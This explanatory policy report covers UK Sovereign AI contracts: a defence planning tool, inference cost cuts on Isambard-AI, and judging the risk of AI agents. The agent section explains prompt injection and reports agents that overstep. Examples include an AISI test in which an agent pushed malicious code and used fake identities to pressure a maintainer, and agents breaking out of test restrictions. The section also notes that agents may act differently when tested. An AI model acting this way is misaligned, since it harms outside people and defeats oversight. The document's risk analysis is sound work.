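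### The contract's place in defence buying

Arondite's project supports Taskforce RAID, a unit set up in June 2026 to get AI to the front line quickly. RAID has £100 million and reports directly to Knighton. It works on intelligence, the electromagnetic environment (such as radio signals and jamming), planning, and autonomous systems. John Healey helped set up the taskforce when he was Defence Secretary.

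The taskforce measures success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", according to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. But the R&D scheme pays for demonstrators, so Arondite could fulfil its contract with a system that works well in a trial and still not meet RAID's measure of success.

The £3.1 million contract is slightly larger than Sovereign AI expected most awards to be, but small for defence. BlackTree's contract is almost 28 times as large. The MOD also has a £900 million framework for AI that helps with decisions, under which 26 suppliers can compete for work on the Army's ASGARD programme. Half of the suppliers are British SMEs, so Arondite's size is not unusual.

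Several of these efforts overlap. The Royal Air Force (RAF)'s Project BOYD is a series of demonstrators that use AI to speed up planning, the UK Defence Journal reported. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) announced Programme FRONTIER in its *UK3* notice. The programme will buy products based on the most advanced AI, starting with tools to reduce cyber risk. Having more than one planning project is useful if someone compares them. The MOD could give Arondite's tool and the RAF's the same exercise and see which produced better plans, though a tool for landing marines and one for directing aircraft would share only some problems.

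Coulter reported for the news site Sifted that founders and investors doubted RAID could overcome the MOD's slow buying. Ministers have tried to speed this up, and since April 2026 the MOD has had a three-month fast lane for software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years. Arondite's R&D award took about two months from the application deadline, so Sovereign AI's scheme was at least as quick as the fast lane for a small contract.

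Buying quickly is risky if the buyers can't judge what they are buying. CSIS cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found AI experts had limited influence on defence purchases. Independent experts help to assess bids in the R&D competition, which partly makes up for this, but they won't be involved when the MOD decides whether to keep the system running.

### Whether a planning tool fits the scheme's purpose

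A company that helps the armed forces plan and fight received 61% of the first £5.1 million from a scheme meant to fix public services, and the NHS received none. People who supported the scheme because they wanted shorter waiting lists might feel misled.

Ministers can fairly reply that *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* listed national security among the aims. Two contracts are also too few to judge the balance between those aims.

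The funding is a better reason to complain than the secrecy or the timing. The government plans to spend £298 billion on the armed forces over four years, and the MOD could have found £3.1 million without help from a scheme that also has to pay for hospital trials. Sovereign AI could address this complaint by publishing how much each department contributes and how much of the £180 million each challenge will receive.

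### Who is responsible for an AI-generated plan

Under the law of armed conflict, a commander who approves an unlawful attack can't avoid responsibility by saying that software suggested it. A tool that only offers options is less worrying than a weapon that selects its own targets, because a person still makes the final decision.

The options still shape the decision. If the tool offers three routes but leaves out the one safest for civilians, a tired commander may never think of it. Officers may also stop checking a tool that has been right many times, just as doctors may stop reading AI-written notes closely. Since Cobalt also connects uncrewed vehicles, the gap between choosing a plan and carrying it out could become quite short.

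In response, the government points to oversight. According to its *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, RAID is exempt from some standard financial and procedural controls but must follow strict policies that ensure "meaningful oversight". The Ministry of Defence has an ethics panel and planned a new group of outside AI experts. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work of its senior officers in charge of the safe and responsible use of AI.

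None of these bodies will be in the headquarters when an officer has four minutes to choose a plan. A trial could check whether the officer's oversight is real by inserting flawed options, such as a route past a hospital mislabelled as a warehouse, and counting how many the planners catch. If they catch 19 out of 20 with an hour to decide but only 11 out of 20 with four minutes, the MOD would know that some of the speed it is paying for comes from less checking.

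Officers may also keep correcting for an old model's errors after it has been replaced. For example, an officer who has learned that model A underestimates travel times in snow might still add time after an overnight change to model B, which doesn't make that mistake. The system should record which model produced each option, and officers should practise with a new model before relying on it.

### Whether a harness is sovereign if its models are foreign

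Arondite is British, but the models in its harness don't have to be. In its June letter, the MOD promised to work with the US government to get access to advanced American models. A British harness around an American model could still look like dependence on American AI.

Large technology companies face a similar criticism. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI give countries more control over their computing and data, but often change how those countries depend on the companies without ending the dependence.

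Britain's control over a model depends on where it runs. A foreign company can cut off access to a model it hosts. It can't easily do that to an open-weight model already installed on a British military network, although it can stop publishing new versions. Britain can also train its own models. Cosine, one of the startups that received public computing time, builds models that run without an internet connection. Its co-founder Yang Li told Resilience Media that sovereign AI is about control, certainty and resilience.

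By that definition, a harness with foreign models can be sovereign enough for many purposes, provided the MOD has a good alternative to switch to. Having four American models protects the MOD if one company fails, but not if the US government restricts all four. The MOD could test this by cutting off the main model without warning during an exercise and timing how long the headquarters takes to produce acceptable plans using a model that no foreign government can withdraw.

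## What does the computing challenge ask for, and can Doubleword halve the cost of AI output?

Sovereign AI wants hardware or software that gets more work out of Britain's public AI computers. It also wants help with "heterogeneous systems", which combine different kinds of chip in one machine. Doubleword won its contract with software.

The business department leads the challenge with the Scaling Inference Lab, which has £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from the department. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, the Lab builds racks (cabinets of connected computers) that each contain one unproven technology. Users run real AI models on each rack, and engineers compare it with commercial systems. One rack will test whether cheaper, older GPUs can still do useful inference. Another, built with Callosum, will give different parts of a job to different chips.

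The Lab tests whole racks because improving one part doesn't always improve the whole computer. If a chip spends 40% of its time calculating and 60% waiting for data, doubling its calculating speed shortens the job by only 20%. ARIA's article *Scaling Compute* (September 2026) describes improvements that disappear in this way, and others that become more valuable once engineers look at the full system.

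Combining different kinds of chip makes sense because inference has two stages. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which mostly takes fast memory. A chip that is excellent for the first stage may be a waste of money for the second.

### The AI Research Resource and how far it will grow

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI, has 1,362 nodes (single computers) with four Nvidia GPUs each, or 5,448 GPUs in total, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Cambridge has Dawn and a newer machine, Zenith, which the University of Cambridge built with the American companies AMD and Dell.

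The former technology department, DSIT, adopted the twentyfold expansion that Clifford had recommended, from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), DSIT also promised to reserve some capacity for new kinds of chip.

Much of the growth should come from a £750 million supercomputer that mixes established and novel hardware. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host it, divides the budget into £150 million for the chips in the advance market commitment, £250 million for other specialised hardware, and £350 million for conventional hardware and the data centre. The first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in 2029/30.

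Startups want far more computing time than the AIRR can offer now. By June 2026 they had submitted more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That would use all of Isambard-AI for almost 17 months.

Better inference software can free some of that time years before the new machine arrives. If inference takes 20% of Isambard-AI's time and the software triples inference output, the same work needs less than 7%, leaving about 13% for research. The software doesn't speed up training new models, which is what many of the startups want to do.

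### Where the cost of inference comes from

Scientific Computing World's *ARIA joins CommonAI to launch Scaling Inference Lab* describes inference as the phase in which most of AI's computing cost and energy use occurs. The cost of each token is simple to calculate:

cost per token = hourly cost of the machine ÷ tokens it produces per hour

The hourly cost covers the building, the staff, the electricity and the purchase price spread over the machine's life. In a presentation, ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing research programme, compared Isambard-AI with a commercial cloud service and arrived at about $50 an hour per node. Cloud prices have changed since then, but the figure is good enough for an example.

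Electricity is a small part of the cost. Four GPUs running at about 550 watts each use 2.2 kilowatts, which costs 55p an hour at 25p per kilowatt-hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the computer doubled that, electricity would be about 3% of the $50. Nearly all the cost is for having the machine, and it stays the same however many tokens the machine produces, so the way to make tokens cheaper is to produce more of them per hour.

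### How software gets more tokens from the same machine

The biggest gain comes from batching, which means answering many requests together. To write one token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. For one user, this takes much longer than the calculation, so most of the chip sits idle. If a thousand users are waiting, the GPU can read the parameters once and write a token for each of them.

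Suppose reading the parameters takes 20 milliseconds, each user's calculation takes 0.02 milliseconds, and the GPU can do both at once.

| Requests answered together | Time for each to get one token | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 ms | 50,000 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 40 ms | 50,000 | 25 |

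Serving extra users costs almost nothing up to 1,000 requests. Beyond that, the calculations take longer than the reading, so adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

While a model generates text, software can also save the results of earlier calculations in a store called the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to process all the text so far again for each new token. The cache takes up memory, which limits how many requests fit in a batch.

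Keeping the cache between requests matters most for AI agents. Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads* explains that an agent sends its entire session back to the model at every turn. If each of 20 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens in total without the cache, but only 20,000 with it.

Engineers can also store and calculate with less precise numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and many GPUs can calculate with 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up and make the answers worse, so someone has to check their quality afterwards.

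Finally, some work can wait. A department that wants to sort 100,000 letters by subject doesn't need the results within seconds, so the machine can do the job overnight, when few people are using it, and in very large batches.

### The threefold gain on Isambard-AI

The threefold gain that the Cabinet Office cites very probably comes from a test that Fergus Finn, Doubleword's co-founder and chief technology officer, described on the company's blog in *Throughputmaxxing* (2026). *Throughputmaxxing* gives enough detail for another engineer to repeat the test.

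Doubleword ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, on one of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes. Each request contained 1,024 tokens of random text, and the model had to write exactly 1,024 tokens in reply. The engineers sent requests as fast as the machine would accept them and increased the number it handled at once until the cache was full.

They began with vLLM, a free program for running models, and had all four GPUs share the work on every request. This produced 5,856 tokens a second. Because of how DeepSeek designed the model, each GPU had to hold a copy of the same cache, which wasted memory. Giving each GPU its own requests and its own cache raised output to 12,802 tokens a second.

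Doubleword next increased the speed by lowering the precision of the calculations. DeepSeek publishes most of the model's parameters as 4-bit numbers, which Isambard-AI's GPUs can't calculate with directly, so vLLM converts them to 16-bit numbers by default. Doubleword fixed a bug in code from the Chinese company Ant Group and used it to run 8-bit calculations instead, reaching 17,634 tokens a second. Finn argues that this shouldn't harm the answers, because DeepSeek trained the model with 8-bit calculations.

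At $50 an hour, the costs work out as follows.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with its suggested settings, slightly adapted | 5,856 | $2.37 |
| Separate requests and cache for each GPU | 12,802 | $1.08 |
| 8-bit calculations as well | 17,634 | $0.79 |
| A further 50% cut (hypothetical) | 35,268 | $0.39 |

Tripling output on the same machine cuts the cost of each token by two thirds. Halving that cost would leave it at one sixth of the original.

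The result is impressive and credible, but the starting point was weak. vLLM had no recommended settings for this type of node, so Doubleword adapted the ones recommended for a different machine. More than half of the cost reduction came from rearranging the work in a way that vLLM already allowed, which any team that knew DeepSeek's models well might have done in its first week.

The test also favoured volume over speed. The node produced 12,802 tokens a second while handling 2,752 requests at once, so each request received fewer than five tokens a second. At that rate, a reply of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, would take about three minutes and 40 seconds. That is fine for sorting letters overnight, but too slow for a civil servant waiting for an answer on screen. A live service would have to run smaller batches, which would make each token cost more.

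The test used random text, whereas real office requests vary in length, and many repeat the same instructions or documents, so the server can reuse some of its earlier work. The test also didn't measure the quality of the answers. Doubleword's government contract should provide better evidence on all of this.

### What Doubleword will build

Researchers from University College London and Oxford founded Doubleword in 2021. Its 18-month contract should end around the middle of 2028. The company calls the project His Majesty's Token Service. Wraight reported that it will give the government access to leading open-weight models running on machines in the UK, starting with the AIRR. Neither the company nor the government seems to have named the models.

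Some officials have already been running their own models. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes the work at what was then the Department for Business and Trade. A shared service should be cheaper than separate ones because of batching, in which a machine processes many requests together. Ten departments might each have a machine answering a few dozen requests at a time, but one machine could handle all of those requests for little more than the cost of serving one department.

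Doubleword will also help the government compare open models with closed ones hosted overseas by testing them on real government work for performance, cost, speed and energy use. This could be the most useful part of the contract, because departments currently have to choose between models largely using public benchmarks, which contain few tasks like answering a letter about a benefits claim.

Doubleword has an interest in the result of the comparison, so officials who do the work should choose the tasks and score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Energy will be the hardest to compare. Doubleword can read the power meter in Bristol, but for a closed model in an American data centre it would have to rely on whatever the owner chose to disclose.

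### Half of what?

No baseline for the 50% target appears to be public, so nobody outside the project can tell whether Doubleword has met it. If the baseline is vLLM's suggested settings, Doubleword passed the target before the contract began, because it had already cut the cost by 67%. But the Cabinet Office describes the new target as building on that earlier work, which suggests a further cut from the improved level. The baseline might also be the price of a closed model.

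Whether Doubleword looks cheap can depend on the baseline. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* puts its costs 90–95% below those of other leading providers. But on 15 November 2026, a price-comparison page by MapleHill Labs, *Doubleword API Pricing* (2026), listed one Doubleword model, GLM 5.3, at $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with a best price elsewhere of $0.07. A gap that wide probably means the services were not alike. List prices also include profit and may leave out discounts, so they are weak evidence of what the tokens cost Doubleword to produce.

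A further halving from the improved level looks possible but hard. Finn measured how long the node took to write one token for every request in a batch, and estimated how fast some parts of that work could go in theory.

| Part of the work | Time taken | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculations with the model's parameters | 30.3 ms | About 9 ms |
| Small adjustments and changes of number format | 12.6 ms | About 2 ms |
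| Communication between GPUs | 10.8 ms | About 3 ms |
| Everything else | 24.6 ms | 24.6 ms, if nothing improves |
| Total | 78.3 ms | About 39 ms |

If Doubleword cut the three largest parts to their theoretical minimum and changed nothing else, the total would fall by almost exactly half. Engineers rarely get that close. But Doubleword also plans to split the work across several nodes, with some processing prompts and others generating answers, which could bring savings the table doesn't include.

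The government could settle the question by publishing a baseline now. It would need to specify a model, a machine, a mix of real requests and a maximum waiting time. It should also set a minimum quality for the answers, or Doubleword could meet the target by switching to a smaller model.

### How much use would repay the £2 million

If Doubleword halves the cost again, from $0.79 to $0.39 per million tokens, each node running the new software would do the work of two. At the 2024 cloud price and $1.30 to the pound, that would save about £337,000 per node a year. Six nodes running all year, fewer than one in 200 of Isambard-AI's total, would save enough to cover the contract.

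The contract involves about 6.6 trillion tokens. If each of Britain's roughly 500,000 civil servants had a model write 20,000 tokens every working day, they would take three years to use them all. Few people use a chatbot that much, but agents that work through long tasks on their own easily could. The contract's value for money therefore depends heavily on whether departments start using agents on a large scale.

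Idle machines threaten the saving more than most technical problems do. The $0.79 figure assumes that the node is always busy. If it is busy only a third of the time, a million tokens cost $2.37, the same as before Doubleword's improvements. A service that civil servants used only during a 45-hour working week would be busy 27% of the time, and its tokens would cost $2.94 per million.

Researchers are queuing for Isambard-AI, so the token service should lend them its nodes at night. That works only if the service can restart quickly in the morning. NVIDIA reported that Doubleword had made models load 70 times faster on Isambard-AI. A model that once took ten minutes to load would now take about nine seconds, and the service could hand back a node whenever demand dropped. This may save more money than faster calculations would.

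### Falling prices and better closed models

Other companies are cutting their costs too. If market prices fell by 4% a month, they would halve in 17 months, and Doubleword could meet its target on time without being any cheaper than its rivals. At the end of the contract, officials should compare the service with what they could buy that week, rather than with prices from December 2026.

Doubleword's skills may also become less rare. Finn cited research in which AI agents made inference up to 8 times faster than a basic version, while a simple automatic search through the settings made it 11.5 times faster. So the agents weren't yet very good at this work, but Finn expects them to improve. If they learn to tune models well, any department with a few capable engineers could get much of the benefit without a specialist supplier.

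Cheaper tokens are also of little use if the answers are worse. Suppose a department asks a model to summarise 10,000 responses to a public consultation, at 2,000 tokens each. At $0.79 per million tokens, this costs about $16, and a further halving of the price would save about $8. If the cheaper model makes mistakes in 5% of the summaries, compared with 3% for a better one, staff have 200 more to correct, which takes almost 17 hours at five minutes each. For this kind of work, the department should choose the more accurate model and give little weight to the token price.

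The best open-weight models have narrowed the gap in quality and are now only a few months behind the leading closed ones. *AI Openness* (2026), by the open-technology campaign group OpenUK, describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a challenger to the best closed models. A model that is a few months behind is good enough for sorting letters or summarising meetings. Government would notice the difference more in difficult programming or legal analysis, where a small improvement in accuracy can save experts a lot of time.

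### Delays and foreign technology

Doubleword's contract will end a few months after the first part of the new supercomputer is due to open. Some of its work so far is specific to the Nvidia GPUs in Isambard-AI. For example, the 8-bit calculations get around a limitation that Nvidia's next generation of chips doesn't have. Zenith has AMD hardware, and the new machine will add chips from several British companies. Doubleword may have to redo much of its tuning for each type of chip, just as departments start to rely on the service.

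The new machine could also be late, which would make Doubleword's work on the old one more valuable. In July DSIT still expected to award the chip contracts over the summer, and the government announced them in December.

Britain would still depend on foreign technology. His Majesty's Token Service will start on American GPUs, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and part of the threefold gain comes from Chinese code. Running a Chinese model in Bristol keeps the government's data in Britain, but officials would still have to test the model for political bias and hidden flaws. They might use a weaker model from a friendlier country for some work.

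The government accepts part of this dependence. Its *UK AI Hardware Plan* rules out copying every part of the global supply chain and aims for strength in a few areas, such as chip design. More efficient software helps modestly, because if a service needs half as many GPUs, Britain has to import half as many for it.

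## What does the AI agent challenge ask for, and how can an agent's risk be judged?

Before an AI agent starts work on an organisation's email or accounts, someone, usually the chief information security officer (CISO) in a large organisation, has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Sovereign AI wants companies to give CISOs, who head security, an evidence-based and "ideally automated" way to make that decision for a specific agent in a specific setting. Its partner on the challenge is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security.

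Companies can also propose ways to lower an agent's risk through design, monitoring and limits on what it can do. A method for judging risk has to cover both resilience and security, because a CISO needs to know what happens if the agent breaks down on a busy Monday or somebody attacks it.

Sovereign AI prefers proposals that many organisations could adopt, "such as those built on open-source frameworks". A company can meet that preference without giving away its whole product. It could build on Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and charge for tests of particular kinds of agent. Openness is useful because a CISO has little reason to trust a score without seeing how it was produced. But developers can tune their agents to pass a public test, so some test cases would have to stay private.

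The government has announced no winner for this challenge, either on 2 December 2026 or since. Possible bidders exist, since the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) has already run a programme on agent security for small British companies. Imperial College London found that government bodies in defence and security want outside testers partly because they lack skilled staff, but that skills gaps also limit the supply of testers.

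### Why agents are harder to judge than ordinary software

An ordinary email program only displays a message, but an agent reads it and decides what to do next. The agent's language model receives the email and the owner's instructions as one run of text, so a stranger can write an email that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Filters stop some of these messages, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote with agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand, describes strong controls on inputs as only a partial remedy.

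The damage a hostile message can do depends on the agent's permissions. The five countries' agencies give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to the agent gains all that access and can approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

An agent can also act differently on the same email from one run to the next, which makes a short test nearly useless for rare failures. By a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of tests passed without a mistake gives roughly the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. An agent that handles 100 test emails without a mistake could therefore still have a failure rate as high as 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a mistake.

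The computing for 30,000 tests of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $120 at the rate Doubleword achieved on Isambard-AI. Writing that many realistic emails and checking what the agent did with each one would cost far more.

### An agent in a council's inbox

Suppose a council's housing team receives 100,000 emails a year and wants an agent to read them, update case records and reply. The quickest setup would let the agent read the whole inbox, open, edit and close any case, and send email from the council's address.

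The table estimates what could go wrong. All the figures are invented, but a CISO would need something like them.

| What goes wrong | Times a year | Cost each time | Yearly cost with broad permissions | Yearly cost with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent files an email under the wrong case | 500 | £20 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| It closes an open case or changes an important detail wrongly | 20 | £1,000 | £20,000 | £2,000 |
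| It emails one resident's details to another | 5 | £5,000 | £25,000 | £5,000 |
| A hostile email makes it leak or alter thousands of records | Once in 20 years | £2 million | £100,000 | £1,000 |
| Total | | | £155,000 | £18,000 |

The last column assumes two changes. The council's ordinary software matches each email to a case and lets the agent open only that case, so a hostile email can do about £20,000 of damage instead of £2 million. Staff also approve every reply and every change to details such as an address or medical need. They catch 90% of the wrong changes and 80% of the misdirected replies.

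Narrower access saves £99,000 a year and takes no staff time once it is working. Approval saves £38,000 but uses some of the time the agent was supposed to free. If staff spend two minutes on each of 5,000 changes and 30 seconds on each of 40,000 replies, approval takes 500 hours. At £25 an hour that costs £12,500, which is still less than it saves. Having staff approve all 100,000 filing decisions as well probably wouldn't be worthwhile, since a wrong one costs only £20.

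The chance of a successful hostile email is the least certain number in the table, and it matters most. If the true chance is up to ten times lower or higher, the yearly cost could range from £65,000 to just over £1 million with broad permissions, but only from about £17,000 to £27,000 with the limits in place. A council that can't estimate the chance of an attack can therefore use the limits to make its decision depend much less on that estimate.

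Money is a poor measure of some failures. If an email from a family that will be homeless tonight goes to the wrong case, a cost of £20 does not reflect the harm. The council could use ordinary software to send any message that mentions eviction or violence straight to a person. The council should also compare the agent with the present system, because tired clerks also misfile emails.

The agent could also stop working. A two-day outage would leave about 800 emails unread, which would take about 67 hours to handle at five minutes each. If the council has moved all its clerks to other jobs by then, nobody will be available to do this work.

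### What current guidance would change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On a strict reading, the council shouldn't run this agent, because housing records often contain details of people's health and finances. An agent that sorted emails by team without opening case records would fit the advice better, although even the emails can be sensitive. The agencies also suggest looking for simpler solutions. An online form for changes of address, for instance, would replace many of the emails without using AI.

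This caution is hard to reconcile with the challenge, which is meant to help agents spread across the economy, unless better methods of judging risk eventually let organisations use agents for more sensitive work.

The NCSC published more detailed interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to start by deciding how much independence an agent needs. A person can approve each action in advance, watch and step in when necessary, or leave the agent to work without review. The council could use a different level for each action, with approval for a change of address and occasional checks on filing.

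Most of the other advice resembles normal practice for managing staff accounts. The agent should have its own identity, so that the records show whether the agent or a clerk changed a case. Its passwords and access keys should expire quickly. It should run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which in this example would connect only to the inbox, the case system and the AI model. The council might at first run the agent only in office hours, when someone is there to notice a problem. The council must always be able to stop the agent immediately.

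The NCSC also warns against relying only on the safeguards that come with a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports a similar warning about written instructions. It is sensible to tell the agent never to reveal another resident's details, but much safer to make it unable to open another resident's case.

Published standards are less specific. ETSI, a European standards body, has set baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223. These can help the council reject a careless supplier, but they don't estimate the risk of a particular agent in a particular housing office. The ICO, the data protection regulator, has published a report on agents and personal data, but describes it as early thinking, not formal guidance.

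A CISO can therefore find plenty of advice on which controls to use, but very little on how much each one lowers the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but acknowledge that weaknesses in current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to check reliably whether an agent is secure. The NCSC and its allies have not solved this problem, and the NCSC is now asking small companies to make progress on it.

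### How often agents fail or can be misled

A large public competition gives some idea of how easily hostile text can mislead agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the competition, in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic situations. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing private data.

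That is a success rate of about 3%, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 29% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and skilled attackers learn from their failures. The models in the competition are also old by now, so the exact rate is out of date. But a council should still ask how well an agent resists repeated attacks, which a single average success rate doesn't show.

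Agents can also overstep without an attacker. The five countries' agencies describe an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. A council agent told to clear a backlog by Friday might close unresolved cases.

AISI saw a much more serious case in July 2026. The *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. Researchers ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

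| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% is not a reliable estimate for an agent handling a council's inbox, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. Even if they had been independent, 43 runs would leave a wide margin of error, from roughly 11% to 35%.

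The incident still matters for ordinary organisations because the agent used deception without being told to, while trying to finish its task. In some runs it overstepped even when it had everything it needed to succeed properly. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports a similar incident in the same month, when OpenAI agents broke out of their restrictions during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

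On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. In its first report, AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

If specialists who had reviewed every run couldn't tell what the agent believed, a CISO is unlikely to find out with a questionnaire. The five countries' agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, so asking a model what it would do may be unreliable, though it is inexpensive and easy to automate. A useful method has to run the agent in a realistic copy of its setting and record what it does.

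### Can a score stay accurate when models change?

The July test is good evidence that changing the model can greatly change the risk. The models faced the same kind of task under similar conditions, and their rates of unauthorised action ranged from zero to 21%. If a supplier replaces the model inside the council's agent, the agent's earlier score may be a poor guide to its risk. The armed forces will face the same problem with Arondite's harness.

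A CISO also cannot assume that newer models are safer. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Good results on one task may also fail to carry over to another. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. That result alone would not have led a reader to expect what happened in July, which involved different models and a different task.

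Tests can also mislead because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, agents may behave differently when tested. An agent with a good score may therefore do worse in real use, and the score won't show by how much.

Even experts let their judgements go out of date. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A council with two security staff could make the same mistake.

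Much of an agent's risk doesn't depend on the model it uses. An agent that can open only one case at a time can't leak thousands of records, provided the council's other software enforces that limit. A CISO can work out the worst possible damage from the list of permissions, and that figure stays valid until someone changes the permissions or finds a way around them. A more capable model is more likely to find a way around them, so the council still has to retest its limits from time to time.

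Automation also helps assess the part of the risk that depends on the model. A company that has built a realistic copy of the council's inbox can run thousands of test emails through a new model in a day. The council could keep using the old model until the results arrive, provided it runs the model on its own machines rather than through a hosted service.

Reliable scoring looks possible for damage but much less so for likelihood. A single number, such as "risk: 34 out of 100", would hide that difference. A CISO would learn more from two figures: the most harm the agent could do with its present permissions, and a range for how often it fails in tests. With both figures, the company should state the exact model and tools it tested, and the figures should expire when the model or any of the tools changes.

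The NCSC can check whether a bidder's method works before recommending it. It could have the bidder score 20 agents already in use in government, then pay independent testers to spend a week attacking a copy of each. If the ten agents with the worst scores failed no more often than the other ten, the scores would not be useful. Repeating the exercise after half the agents had changed models would show how quickly the scores go out of date.

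## What happens after a demonstration succeeds?

The R&D contract ends, and no public body has to buy the product. The contract pays only for developing and testing the technology, so a hospital or army unit that wants to keep using the product has to buy it separately from its own budget. The government hopes that some public bodies will, and Sovereign AI describes its contracts as a way to "create a pathway to wider commercialisation".

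Sovereign AI can't order departments to award a contract after a successful demonstration. The National Audit Office explained in *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) that the centre of government sets the overall direction, but individual departments award the contracts.

### From six wards to the whole hospital

Suppose software that predicts hospital discharges has done well in a trial on six wards, during which the government paid for the company's engineers. The hospital now needs evidence that the benefit justifies the full price. Suppose also that installation costs £150,000 however many wards use the software.

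| | 6 trial wards | 40 wards, same benefit per ward | 40 wards, half the benefit per ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | £120,000 | £800,000 | £400,000 |
| Yearly licence fees | £48,000 | £320,000 | £320,000 |
| Yearly support and training | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Yearly gain | £12,000 | £420,000 | £20,000 |
| Time to recover the installation cost | 12.5 years | About 4 months | 7.5 years |

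The software is very good value for the whole hospital if the other wards benefit as much as the first six, but barely worth having if they benefit half as much. Wards that volunteer for trials often have keen staff, so a company should try to include a few that didn't volunteer.

Someone with a budget also has to want the product. The computing department might pay for the licence while A&E gets the benefit of moving its patients into beds sooner. Government funding tends to favour new projects over continuing ones, according to GovInsider's *Fragmentation as a major feature of the system*, an article on an official review of digital government. The hospital may therefore find it easier to get money for a second pilot than for a licence to keep using the first product.

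The timing of government funding can be just as awkward. Doubleword's contract should end around the middle of 2028, a few months after the government's financial year starts in April. If officials wait for the final results before asking for money, they may not get any until April 2029. Over nine months, a company that spends £150,000 a month to keep its team together would need £1.35 million, about two thirds of the value of Doubleword's contract.

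*Move Fast and Break Things?* (Davies, McBride and Kleinaltenkamp, 2025) describes this kind of problem, based on interviews with 32 people involved in selling technology to the British public sector. The study found that budgets, staffing and changes of strategy make government purchasing erratic, so startups find it both too slow and too rushed. The interviewees probably included more critics of the system than a random sample would, but founders, investors and officials all took part.

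Old computer systems are another obstacle, because a makeshift connection to patient records that works for six wards may not work for 40. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that about 28% of central government's systems were out of date. The National Audit Office has warned that departments can easily divert money meant for replacing such systems.

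Finally, the hospital needs someone to call when the software fails at three in the morning. A startup with 15 engineers may not be able to offer that, and might have to work with a larger company that already supports hospital systems.

### Why the R&D contract can't become a purchase

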